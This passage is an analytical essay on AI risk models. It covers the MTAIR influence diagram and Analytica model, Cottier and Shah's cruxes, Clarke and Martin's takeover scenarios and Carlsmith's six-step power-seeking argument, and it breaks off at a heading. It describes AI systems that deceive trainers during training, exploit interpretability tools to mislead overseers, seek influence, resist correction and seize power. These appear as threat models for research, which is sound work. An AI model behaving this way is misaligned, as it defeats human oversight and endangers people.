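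The box "Inconspicuous failure?" concerns whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Cottier and Shah think this depends heavily on the related question "Agentive AGI?", because a goal-directed AI might find a way around each safeguard, or make the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom warns of. Answering yes to both questions supports the approach called "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", since people who cannot see a failure coming need to be almost certain of safety in advance.

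A reader who answers no to the first question can expect failures to be easier to spot, and may be content to "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go". Trial and error takes time, so this reader must also doubt that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. A reader who thinks nobody has yet defined agency well enough to answer the question can choose "Defer".

Two researchers who argue about whether to look for proofs or run experiments may really disagree about what kind of machine people will build. The diagram makes that easier to notice than a long essay defending either method would.

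### What the drawing had no room for

One reader objected in the comments that the diagram covered only accidents and left out misuse and structural risks, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. The same reader pointed out that even the debate about accidents depends on how careful developers will be. Shah had argued that AI companies would probably be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Others reply that a company bears only part of the harm from extinction, so it will take too little care. Course correction depends on developers being cautious enough to do it, as well as on whether it is technically possible.

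Cottier agreed that this was a real crux and said it would be good to expand the diagram in that direction. He said the authors chose the scope based on their personal interests as well as importance, and he thought too little had been written on misuse and structural risk to support a similar map. The diagram also has no box for when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it soon may prefer to work on today's machine learning, because a new mathematical theory would take too long.

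Another reader questioned an arrow from agent-like AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically, and suggested that the arrow should point instead to a box about failing to give an AI the intended goal. Cottier replied that such an arrow might make sense, but that the connection seemed too weak to include given the diagram's "clutter budget".

Because of the limit on clutter, a missing arrow could mean either that two ideas are unrelated or that the authors ran out of room. In 2021 a third reader began to rebuild the diagram in software for Bayesian networks and found several gaps. For example, no arrow ran from AI services to course correction, although better tools would presumably help people notice and fix mistakes. In a Bayesian network, however, a missing arrow specifically implies that one node gives no further information about another once the second node's direct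 inputs are known.

### From a drawing to a software model

The MTAIR team published its first posts in August 2021. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the work, and Cottier joined them. The laboratory funded the project for one year under its earlier title, "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", and a charitable fund later supported some of the team. The project's page, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, lists two aims, mapping how the disputed hypotheses relate to one another and turning the map into software that accepts probabilities as inputs.

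Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) collected the results in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, which is mainly about the structure of the arguments. Englander and others then worked on adding numbers to that structure.

Analytica let the team include more detail without cluttering the diagram. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show another diagram that may contain further modules. A node can also appear in a second place as an "alias", a copy with its name in italics. Readers can start from an overview and open only the debates that interest them. However, an arrow between two modules may represent a single link between two nodes several layers down, so the overview shows that two debates are connected but not how.

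*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), the fourth post in the series, defines the team's central term, HLMI, as machines that can, "individually or collectively", perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or learn them quickly. A network of services can therefore count as HLMI, and the definition does not settle the question in Cottier and Shah's "Agentive AGI?" box.

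### The inputs: hardware, methods and analogies

The overview starts from five inputs: hardware, AI progress, neuroscience, a race to HLMI, and analogies with other kinds of intelligence. These lead to modules on how and when HLMI arrives, then to modules on takeoff and on the goals AI systems acquire in training. Safety research affects these middle modules, and the map ends in catastrophic outcomes with or without a decisive strategic advantage.

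The hardware module estimates how much computing power an HLMI project could buy in a given year:

computing power available = project budget ÷ cost per unit of computing power

The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It follows the recent steep trend for an uncertain number of years, then grows with the world economy. If companies race to HLMI, it rises to the share of world output that technology firms spend on research and development. If a government makes HLMI a national project, it rises to about 1% of the richest country's output, comparable to the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

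The model then considers seven ways of building HLMI:

- evolutionary algorithms
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- a hybrid of statistical and symbolic methods
- designs based on cognitive science
- simulating a brain
- borrowing the brain's low-level mechanisms without copying its overall structure
- methods that nobody has proposed yet

Each generally needs enough hardware and the right software, and the first to succeed sets the date.

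This arrangement introduces two errors that partly offset each other. Suppose two methods would each succeed in 2040, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be five years early or five years late. The model uses the earlier estimate, which is 2035 in three cases out of four, so on average it gives a date of mid-2037. But each method also needs both hardware and software, so the model uses the later of those two dates, which by the same reasoning makes the estimate too late. The team noted both biases, did not know which was larger, and corrected for neither.

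A second estimate ignores how HLMI might work and asks how long comparable projects have taken. The chance of success in a given year is:

P = 1 / (Y + m)

Y is the number of years people have pursued HLMI without success, and the team chooses m to match the record of similar projects. As a rough example, it counted two successes (nuclear energy and the internet) and one continuing effort (a cure for cancer) in 88 years of combined work. That success rate, about 2.3% a year, gives an m of 44. If the pursuit of HLMI began in 1956, the chance for 2022 was 1 / (66 + 44), or 0.9%. Under this formula, each year of failure lowers the next year's chance, however much AI systems have improved. The model therefore averages this estimate with others, including the one based on specific methods.

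The analogies module is about how hard it is to make an AI slightly more intelligent once it reaches roughly human level, which affects much of the map. Its evidence comes from human evolution, the brain, human culture, the history of AI and recent machine learning. One argument is that the human genome is small, so the brain's design must be fairly simple, and other simple designs might work too.

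The team keeps the truth of such a claim separate from its relevance to AI. Suppose the brain's cortex has a 60% chance of having a uniform structure if AI is easy to improve, and a 40% chance if it is hard. Someone who started at even odds and learned that the cortex is uniform would raise the probability that AI is easy to improve to 60%. Five pieces of evidence of that strength would raise it to 88%. The method assumes that each piece is independent of the others once the difficulty of improving AI is known. That is doubtful when several of them concern the same brain, and if they overlap, 88% is too high.

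### Four views of takeoff

The takeoff modules have four outputs. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses them to compare the views of AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, economist Robin Hanson, and an unnamed sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improving AI cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
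| Will capabilities jump around HLMI for some other reason? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Will many projects have comparable HLMI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about what happens before it. In Christiano's version, the world economy first doubles at least once at an unusual but visible pace, so people have some warning.

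The model separates the explosion from the jump because they have different causes. A jump could happen if the last piece of software acts as a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. A nearly complete brain simulation, for instance, may be of little use until it is finished. A jump is also more likely if few breakthroughs remain, because each one then accounts for more of the remaining progress. The team provisionally defined "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, and "a huge number" as more than ten paradigms and 100 breakthroughs.

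The model measures intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on a single scale, which the post identifies as a weakness. In the post's example, a future language model's accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%. The gain looks small and on trend, but if the better model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, it could run a company, while its predecessor could only write news articles. The answer at the node for whether capabilities will jump therefore depends on which of the three qualities the user measures.

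### From an agent-like AI to too little time

The team illustrated the map with an example that links several debates. If HLMI is agent-like, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. If it succeeds, takeoff may be very fast, which would leave people less time to correct mistakes.

The second link, from self-improvement to takeoff, depends on three conditions. Improvements must not become rapidly harder to find. There must be no upper limit close to the human level. Progress must also depend mainly on the researchers' intelligence rather than on slow physical processes such as experiments.

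The first condition makes a large difference. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If every design takes the same amount of work, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If the work doubles with each design, every generation takes 12 months and growth is steady. If it triples, the next design takes 18 months and the one after that 27. In the post, difficulty is "strongly increasing" if it grows exponentially or faster, as in the last two cases, and the model then rules out an explosion through better software.

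HLMI systems could also cause an explosion through hardware, by designing and producing computers that run more HLMI systems, which then produce still more computers. The model allows an explosion through software or through hardware, but not one that needs both to improve together, even though this is possible according to the post.

If there is an explosion, the model assumes that economic growth will accelerate along with AI. Otherwise, it assumes faster but steady growth, at a rate based on how much growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That comparison alone would suggest an economy that doubles in days to weeks, and the model adjusts the figure for how hard it is to improve AI. The post says this part needs much more detail because regulation and slow political processes might delay the effects.

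The first link, from agency to self-improvement, is weaker in the detailed model than in the team's example. None of the three conditions mentions agency, and the post says that an eventual explosion does not depend directly on which type of HLMI comes first. Researchers could use a collection of non-agentic services to automate AI research and start the same feedback. Agency matters more at the end of the chain, because an AI that seeks influence has a reason to hide its mistakes, which makes them harder to find in the time that the speed of improvement allows.

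### How training could produce an AI that resists correction

The map connects this problem to the way people train AI systems. *Modeling risks from learned optimization* (2021), the fifth post, deals with "mesa-optimizers", learned algorithms that search for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the one the trainers intended. Suppose a programmer trains a system to find its way out of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The system may learn to search efficiently for red doors, and in a new maze with a green exit it will go to a red door instead.

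The module has four conditions joined by AND:

1. HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer's objective fits the training situation but not others.
3. The mismatch is serious enough to make the system unsafe.
4. People fail to stop its deployment.

The first condition depends partly on the type of HLMI. Deep learning could produce a mesa-optimizer, but copying a brain doesn't involve the relevant kind of training. Training on a general task, such as predicting the next word in any text, may favour mesa-optimizers if searching for solutions works across more subjects than a collection of specialised tricks does. The team found little debate about the second condition, because a system can do well in training with many objectives other than the intended one.

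The dispute over deception bears on the third condition. The post compares a deceptive AI to an employee who works hard during a trial period to get a permanent job and then does as little as possible. One argument for expecting deception is that an AI with almost any objective could have a reason to deceive its trainers, whereas an AI that sincerely tries to learn what they want needs one particular objective. The arguments against are that a deceptive AI has to care about what happens after training and understand how training works, and that it may be unable to protect its objective from being changed during training.

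To prevent deployment, people must both recognise that the system is unsafe and coordinate to stop it. Tools that reveal how an AI reaches its decisions could help people recognise the danger. But an AI might also learn to exploit weaknesses in the tools, leaving its overseers more confident than before. In the model, research on these tools can therefore increase the risk as well as reduce it.

The team based the module mostly on one series of articles, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and did not explicitly model the alternatives it had reviewed. People who think the series describes the problem badly can therefore assign low probabilities to its steps, but they cannot enter their own account of how training goes wrong.

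### Two routes to safety

In the MTAIR map, HLMI is misaligned only if somebody builds it, nobody has aligned it ahead of time, and people cannot correct course as they go. Aligning it ahead of time or correcting course along the way is therefore enough to prevent misalignment.

"Aligned ahead of time" means researchers solve the alignment problem before HLMI appears or before some earlier point of no return. The module covers two lines of research, one on the mathematical foundations of reliable agents and one on writing down human values in a form a machine can pursue. If either succeeds, the speed of progress after HLMI matters much less, because the system does not need correcting.

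"Correct course as we go" means that the first HLMI may have faults but people can repair them. Repairing them is straightforward if the system is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. If it is not, success depends on whether people notice the misbehaviour and have time to act. Alternatively, systems close to HLMI might help solve the problem by advancing safety research more than AI capabilities.

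The routes' names can be misleading. The most detailed research module concerns iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal to train an AI to imitate a person who works with many copies of an earlier version of the AI, and then repeat the process. Researchers would have to complete IDA before HLMI arrives, but its success counts towards the second route because it would make HLMI corrigible.

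In the model, IDA succeeds only if the research is ready before HLMI, the method is competitive enough that developers are not tempted by a cheaper or more capable alternative, and a system that perfectly satisfies the training objective is trying to do what people want. To check the first condition, the model compares the date when the research is ready with the date of HLMI, adding some time in case an alarming event leads people to speed up safety work. The team was unsure how to estimate the research date or the value of partial success.

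A third way to avoid misaligned HLMI is never to build it. The team acknowledged that humanity could coordinate to do this, but left the possibility out of the model.

### Arrows of inference and missing loops

As in other influence diagrams, an arrow in the MTAIR map means that one item is evidence about another, and some arrows run in a direction that causation could not. The team says that the map is not a causal model as such.

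For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* draws an arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, and acknowledges that this may seem backwards. The arrow represents an inference rather than a cause. If HLMI is coming soon, few breakthroughs can remain.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses the model to choose a policy. Suppose a treaty delays HLMI by ten years. If a user enters the later date, the model will raise its estimate of how many breakthroughs remain, and so lower the probability of a sudden jump. But the treaty has not increased the number of breakthroughs required. The later date would be evidence of a harder problem only if nobody had imposed it. To predict the effects of a funding decision, which the overview also includes, the model needs causal arrows all the way from the decision to the outcome.

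The map is also acyclic. Analytica sometimes draws a double-headed arrow between two modules to show that one contains an alias from the other, but this does not represent feedback. The team says the model does not handle feedback well. For example, it does not show how AI might grow the economy before HLMI and so pay for more AI, or how spending on hardware might lower hardware costs and encourage more spending.

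The race to HLMI is therefore an input. A race raises budgets and investment in better algorithms, which brings HLMI closer. It also encourages secrecy and makes leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb their competitors. But no arrow leads back to the race from an approaching HLMI or a rival's success. Users of MTAIR must set the race's intensity in advance, and nothing later in the model can change it, unlike in the earlier causal loop diagram of the laboratory and its rival.

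The post on learned optimization also does not connect the race to the final decision to stop deployment. It explains what would help people recognise an unsafe system, but not what would then make them unwilling to coordinate. A reader had raised a similar question, about careful developers, in response to the 2019 diagram.

The team could have represented some feedback within its existing method. The intelligence explosion is a reinforcing loop, and the model reduces it to a node for whether the loop will take off. A similar node could represent whether a race will escalate, though it would not show how or when someone could interrupt the race. The team could also have drawn the race once for each year, or used the time-lagged loops that Analytica accepts, so the restriction came from its model, not the software.

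### Shared assumptions and unfinished modules

The map's main contribution was to show that debates usually held separately depend on the same assumptions. If AI is easy to improve around the human level, several methods of building HLMI become more promising, fewer breakthroughs are still needed, sudden progress becomes more likely, and a leading project can gain more by buying hardware. An author who cites early HLMI, sudden progress and a dominant leading project as three separate reasons for concern may be counting one assumption three times.

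Shared assumptions also affect the two routes to safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HLMI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that each route has an 80% chance of failing if it arrives early and a 20% chance if it arrives late. Each route then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and treating the two as independent would give a 25% chance that both fail. If they are independent apart from timing, the correct figure is 34%, because early arrival makes both more likely to fail. Clarke and colleagues' map can show this kind of dependence without reliable probabilities.

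The team called the whole model preliminary and described its treatment of safety research as much less finished than the rest. The module on foundational research was a simple placeholder, because specialists could not agree even on what they disagreed about. The model gave each safety method a largely separate path, so research into the inner workings of AI systems, which may contribute to several methods at once, did not fit. The team had not yet modelled several other research programmes, partly because few of their supporters had explained what success would look like.

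The 2021 model has gaps in the chain from agency to takeoff. The module on whether HLMI will be an agent that maximises a fixed objective was still in progress, although in 2019 Cottier and Shah had treated agency as one of the strongest cruxes. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also calls for more detail on whether physical processes will limit AI progress, which it describes as a significant point of disagreement. The model represents this dispute with a single node, so people who disagree about laboratory experiments, chip factories or training time can only enter different probabilities for that node.

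## How the MTAIR map represents takeover and loss of control

The last part of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* contains the outcomes to which all the earlier modules lead. These outcomes are points of no return, states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. The team did not model the catastrophes themselves in detail because they could unfold in so many ways. For example, if a hostile AI system gained power over every government, the map would not show whether people eventually died from an engineered virus or a slow loss of farmland.

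The map's outputs fall into two groups. In the first, "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and uses it disastrously. In the second, "Loss of Control", nobody gains a DSA, but humanity loses control of its future through the combined effect of many AI systems. This meaning of "loss of control" is narrower than the everyday one, because a single AI that escaped from its developers and took over the world would belong to the first group.

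### The takeover branch

A "project" may be a company team, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue group. It includes the HLMI systems as well as anyone able to direct them. Redrawn as a fault tree, the branch looks like this:

- A misaligned project gains a DSA (AND)
  - The leading project gains a DSA (AND)
    - It is able to
    - It chooses to (OR)
      - Its HLMI seeks influence
      - Its HLMI obeys the developers, who tell it to pursue a DSA
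  - The leading project is misaligned (OR)
    - Its HLMI is misaligned
    - Its HLMI is not misaligned, but the people in charge cause an existential catastrophe

The second option under each OR gate allows for a disaster without any technical failure. For example, a military's AI might obey commanders who want a permanent dictatorship. The team calls this existential misuse. One reader had complained that Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram omitted misuse, and this route adds one form of it to the map. However, the map does not count it as a catastrophe if well-meaning developers take over the world with an obedient AI, although many people would object to that outcome.

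The two OR gates are not independent, because misaligned HLMI makes both conditions more likely. Suppose that the leading project can gain a DSA, and that its HLMI has a 50% chance of being misaligned and always seeks influence if it is. If the HLMI is obedient, there is a 10% chance that the developers are malicious, and only malicious developers pursue a DSA. The project then chooses a DSA in 55% of cases and is misaligned, through its HLMI or its developers, in those same cases, so the risk is 55%. Multiplying the two figures as if they were independent would give about 30%.

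"Influence-seeking" here means that an AI tends to increase its ability to manipulate people because this helps it achieve something else, even if control is not its explicit goal. It may become more persuasive, or acquire resources it can use to manipulate people.

The map uses several kinds of evidence about whether HLMI will seek influence. One node combines analogies to organisms, companies and states, which all seek influence to varying degrees. Another input is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that capable, rational agents with very different final goals will all pursue resources, self-preservation and influence. Users must judge how strong the thesis is in general and how well HLMI fits its conditions. Someone might accept that an ideally rational agent would seek influence but doubt that HLMI will resemble one.

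Deception is another input. An AI that behaves well in training so that people will deploy it is already seeking influence in a sense, but it might stop seeking influence after deployment, so the team kept deception and influence-seeking as separate nodes. Both are also inputs to the module on correcting course, so either trait makes HLMI more likely to stay misaligned and to take power.

### Three ways to a decisive advantage

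A project can gain a DSA only if governing systems fail to stop it. These include governments, institutions, laws and norms, and also other AI systems, such as those of rival projects. If they fail, the map has three routes:

- Several HLMI systems form a coalition.
- The first HLMI gains a DSA before it has any rivals.
- One HLMI among many gains a DSA over all the others.

The likely route depends partly on how widely HLMI is distributed. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a sudden jump in capabilities would favour a single leader, as would high fixed costs, which keep competitors out, and large gains from extra hardware, which the leader can buy with its profits. Concentration is less likely if imitation is easy or if AI systems can trade improvements to their code. Faster growth tends to help the leader, but even an intelligence explosion does not guarantee one dominant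 project, since all projects might accelerate together.

It is also unclear how large an advantage a project would need. Hitler first took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his takeover of Europe, not before it. Investors have gained control of companies with borrowed money. If AI systems cannot manipulate people in similar ways, a project might need direct control of a large fraction of the world's resources.

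Given this uncertainty, the team treated half of world output as an upper bound on the advantage needed. The "economic takeover" submodule estimates whether a project could reach that level. Because a smaller advantage may be enough, the result is a lower bound on the probability of a decisive strategic advantage. Another node accounts for manipulation, new technology and the seizure of resources.

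Half of world output is a questionable upper bound, because a company that produced that much could still face hostile governments with nuclear weapons. The map can represent their resistance through the barrier of governing systems, but then reaching the economic threshold is not enough by itself.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the economic takeover submodule, the project does not seize resources, influence people or attack anyone. It simply outgrows everyone else. The team describes the logic in words, and the formula below is a reconstruction of it. Suppose a project starts with a share s of world output and grows at a continuous rate g, while the rest of the world grows at a rate r. It reaches half of world output after this many years:

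T = ln((1 − s) / s) / (g − r)

The fraction (1 − s) / s is the number of times larger the rest of the world is at the start. If the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, the results are:

| Project's growth | Starting with 1% of world output | Starting with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year (doubling about every eight months) | 4.7 years | 7.1 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 13 weeks | 20 weeks |

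The starting size matters less than the speed. A project that begins ten times smaller needs only about 50% longer.

The map compares this time with the project's lead over its rivals. It estimates the lead from the leads of other large engineering projects and from how much of the lead would survive takeoff. With a one-year lead, the project that doubles every two weeks succeeds easily, while the slower one falls far short. If everyone else then starts growing just as fast, the slower project's share stays at about 2.6%.

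The calculation's weak point is the difference between the two growth rates. The team "naively" assumes that the project grows about as fast as the economy does after HLMI. But if the whole economy grows at that rate, the project's share of it never changes. The calculation works only if the rest of the world receives little of the new growth until the lead ends, and a project that earns money by selling AI services would spread that growth to its customers.

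A later essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), takes up this problem, mainly for countries. It assumes that AI makes larger economies grow faster, so a bigger economy pulls steadily further ahead. But if one country produces 25% of world output and the others trade with one another, their bloc is the larger economy and outgrows the leader. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which MTAIR treats as the end point.

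The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads. American AI systems might teach workers in German factories how to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they would not speed up a hundredfold just because the leader's research did. This is a good answer to worries about spies but is less persuasive about trade, since the AI systems sold abroad would themselves do the teaching.

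A single company would find it even harder. Forethought supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before it loses its lead in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so to catch up in that time the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, although a later note describes faster growth as more plausible if AI has already greatly improved its own software. With one doubling a year, the company would need a lead of more than eight years, even if the rest of the world did not grow.

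MTAIR's submodule also treats the lead as given, though growth could lengthen it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower whose current positions affect their later growth. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, better AI may speed up AI research, wider use may produce data that improves the AI, and extra income may pay for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of technology can reduce the lead. Sytsma looked for cases in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

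Sytsma's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that 40% to 60% of simulations reached that hundredfold gap, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. These percentages are not forecasts, because the simulations drew the strength of AI self-improvement uniformly from a wide range, and in more than 60% of that range a technology gap widens by itself. About 96% of the hundredfold gaps involved such a value. In the other 4%, the leader became dominant without self-improving AI, nearly always by reinvesting its income in hardware. Because the model assumes that AI systems are reliable and under control, it can help assess whether a project could gain a DSA, but not whether catastrophe would follow.

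### Loss of control without a DSA

The map has three other outcomes if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The team took the names of two of them from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) but defines them more broadly.

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, HLMI systems pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, and send civilization irreversibly off course. Christiano gives the example of automated law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, and informed observers may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

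In a correlated automation failure, misaligned systems seek influence and behave well while that serves them. Christiano expects the failure to begin at a vulnerable moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail first, and the disruption pushes others into unfamiliar situations, where they fail too. People are then left with AI systems they probably cannot get rid of.

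The third outcome, "Extreme Moloch", takes its name from the essay *Meditations on Moloch*. HLMI helps individuals and groups get more of what they want, but competition between them destroys most of the potential value. For instance, two states with perfectly obedient AI systems might spend nearly everything they have on weapons against each other.

| Precondition | Slow-rolling catastrophe | Correlated automation failure | Extreme Moloch |
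|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains a DSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI is misaligned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Society depends on AI | Probably | Probably | No |
| Additional condition | Proxies differ from human wishes enough to threaten humanity's future | HLMI systems seek influence | Extreme competition destroys what people value |

Dependence on AI matters because people could otherwise switch the systems off or recover after a collapse. In the map, dependence becomes more likely if there are strong incentives to remove humans from decisions and if HLMI makes the economy grow faster. Extreme Moloch does not require dependence, because people could use AI to compete destructively even if they could still do without it.

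The first row of the table implies that a policy that makes a DSA less likely reduces the total risk by less than it reduces the risk of a DSA. Suppose that HLMI is misaligned, that there is a 40% chance of a DSA, and that without one there is a 50% chance of losing control anyway. The total risk is 70%. If stronger institutions halve the chance of a DSA, the total falls only to 60%, because half of the cases in which they prevent a DSA still end in loss of control.

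The two groups are also hard to separate. A coalition of HLMI systems that gains a DSA counts as a takeover, while influence-seeking systems that collectively take power from humans count as a correlated automation failure. In Christiano's version, the systems need not form a coalition, since each may respond separately to the same crisis. But the team's broader definition covers collective seizures of power "through whatever means", so two users could classify the same event differently.

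The map has no obvious place for gradual disempowerment by AI systems that work as intended. The slow-rolling outcome requires misaligned AI, and Extreme Moloch requires destructive competition, but gradual disempowerment might involve neither.

The team acknowledged that the map's logic here was more binary than they thought justified. The outcomes should not have sharp boundaries between them, and the causes should make them more or less likely rather than determine whether they occur. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy, but the map treats these cases as leading to separate outcomes.

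The map also omits recovery from a temporary loss of control. If people sometimes regain control after a large automation failure, the map overstates the risk from such failures and cannot show the benefit of preparations such as manual backups for power grids.

The map also does not allow for a mix of aligned and misaligned HLMI systems, because it represents alignment as a single outcome for HLMI as a whole. This fits badly with the DSA module, in which rival AI systems can help block a takeover, since whether they would do so on humanity's behalf presumably depends on their goals.

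### Seven takeover stories as an alternative

The team referred readers to Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) for a more detailed and up-to-date treatment. Clarke and Martin define an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. They compare seven published stories by whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and where the bad goals come from. These goals can come from "outer" misalignment, where people train an AI on the wrong objective, or "inner" misalignment, where the AI acquires a different objective from the one in training.

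| Story | Sudden jump? | One AI or many? | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Yes | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | No | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to a DSA | No | One | Outer or inner |

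Three of the stories have identical entries. Clarke and Martin improve most clearly on the MTAIR map here, because they arrange the stories by how badly the training objective fits human wishes, while the map has only a single condition, that proxies differ enough from those wishes.

In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue a rich set of measures and human feedback. The world continues to look fairly good, and Clarke and Martin give perhaps a 50% chance that the systems leave some people alone. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", the measures are easier to fool. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People fix that problem, but later systems learn to control what the sensors show. Production Web is worse because companies train systems simply to maximise output. The systems use up drinking water and oxygen, and everyone dies.

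As the objective gets worse, the point of no return comes earlier and visible accidents become more likely. Stronger competitive pressure is then also needed to explain why people keep deploying the systems after the accidents.

The typology is narrower than the map in other respects. It excludes Extreme Moloch and deliberate misuse, since neither requires AI with undesirable goals. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers how an existential catastrophe from AI would happen, assuming one did. On average, respondents gave 49% to a superintelligent takeover and the two parts of *What failure looks like* combined, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other scenarios. The typology could replace the map's categories but not its calculations, because it has no method for combining probabilities.

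In a follow-up the same month, *Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios*, Martin and Clarke (2021) examined what the stories assume about society. A fast takeover needs an AI that can seize power starting with almost nothing. In a slow one, people give the systems factories, money and authority over several years, so a story of this kind needs a reason why they ignore the warnings. Martin and Clarke cite one precedent for restraint, that governments did not use nuclear weapons in every war where these might have given them a temporary advantage, and one for ignoring warnings, that the world kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change.

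They also ask how far people can get by correcting each fault as it appears. If such fixes always work, the outcome is good. If they never work, early accidents may frighten people into slowing down. The most dangerous case is when fixes work on weaker systems, which encourages people to hand over more power, and then fail on stronger ones. In MTAIR's module on correcting course, success only lowers the risk of misaligned HLMI, so the module cannot represent early fixes that make a later disaster more likely.

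## Probabilities in the Analytica model

In 2023, members of the MTAIR project published an interactive model that calculates a probability of existential catastrophe. It runs in a web browser and has about 150 objects. Its core is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which is much shorter than the project's map and breaks one route to catastrophe into six propositions. The model uses the same Analytica software as the map but does not quantify the map itself, so the map's hardware budgets, breakthroughs and takeoff speeds affect the result only if users consider them when setting the six sliders.

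The team hoped that a shared model would help people who disagree about AI, as one had in California. Twenty-two organisations there, including oil companies and environmental groups, had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore platforms. A model of the options led 20 of them to support the same plan. The comparison may be too hopeful, because those organisations were deciding about existing structures, while the sliders concern unprecedented events.

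### Six propositions and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the danger from "APS systems", which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could gain from having power over people. The propositions concern the period up to 2070, and each estimate assumes that all the earlier propositions are true.

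| Proposition | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
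| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for doubt are more informative than the total probability. He gives the second proposition a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning as agents. Cottier and Shah's box "Agentive AGI?" covers the same alternative. The third estimate is only 40% partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system actively hides them. On the fifth, Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of human disempowerment.

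Because each estimate is conditional on the earlier propositions, the estimates can be multiplied even if the propositions are not independent. But people have to imagine that the earlier propositions are true and adjust their views accordingly, and Carlsmith warns that they may not manage this. The number of steps can also affect the result. If people hesitate to put any step above 90%, splitting an argument into ten more steps cuts the result by about two thirds, even if all ten are nearly certain.

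As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three propositions with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The check is weak because he made both sets of estimates and already knew the first result. Using low and high estimates for the six propositions gave results from about 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith also treats 5% as a lower bound, even for this kind of catastrophe, because the estimate leaves out some ways it could happen. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second proposition. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

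In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the six propositions. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six propositions, so it does not show which of them now looks more likely.

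### What the reviewers answered

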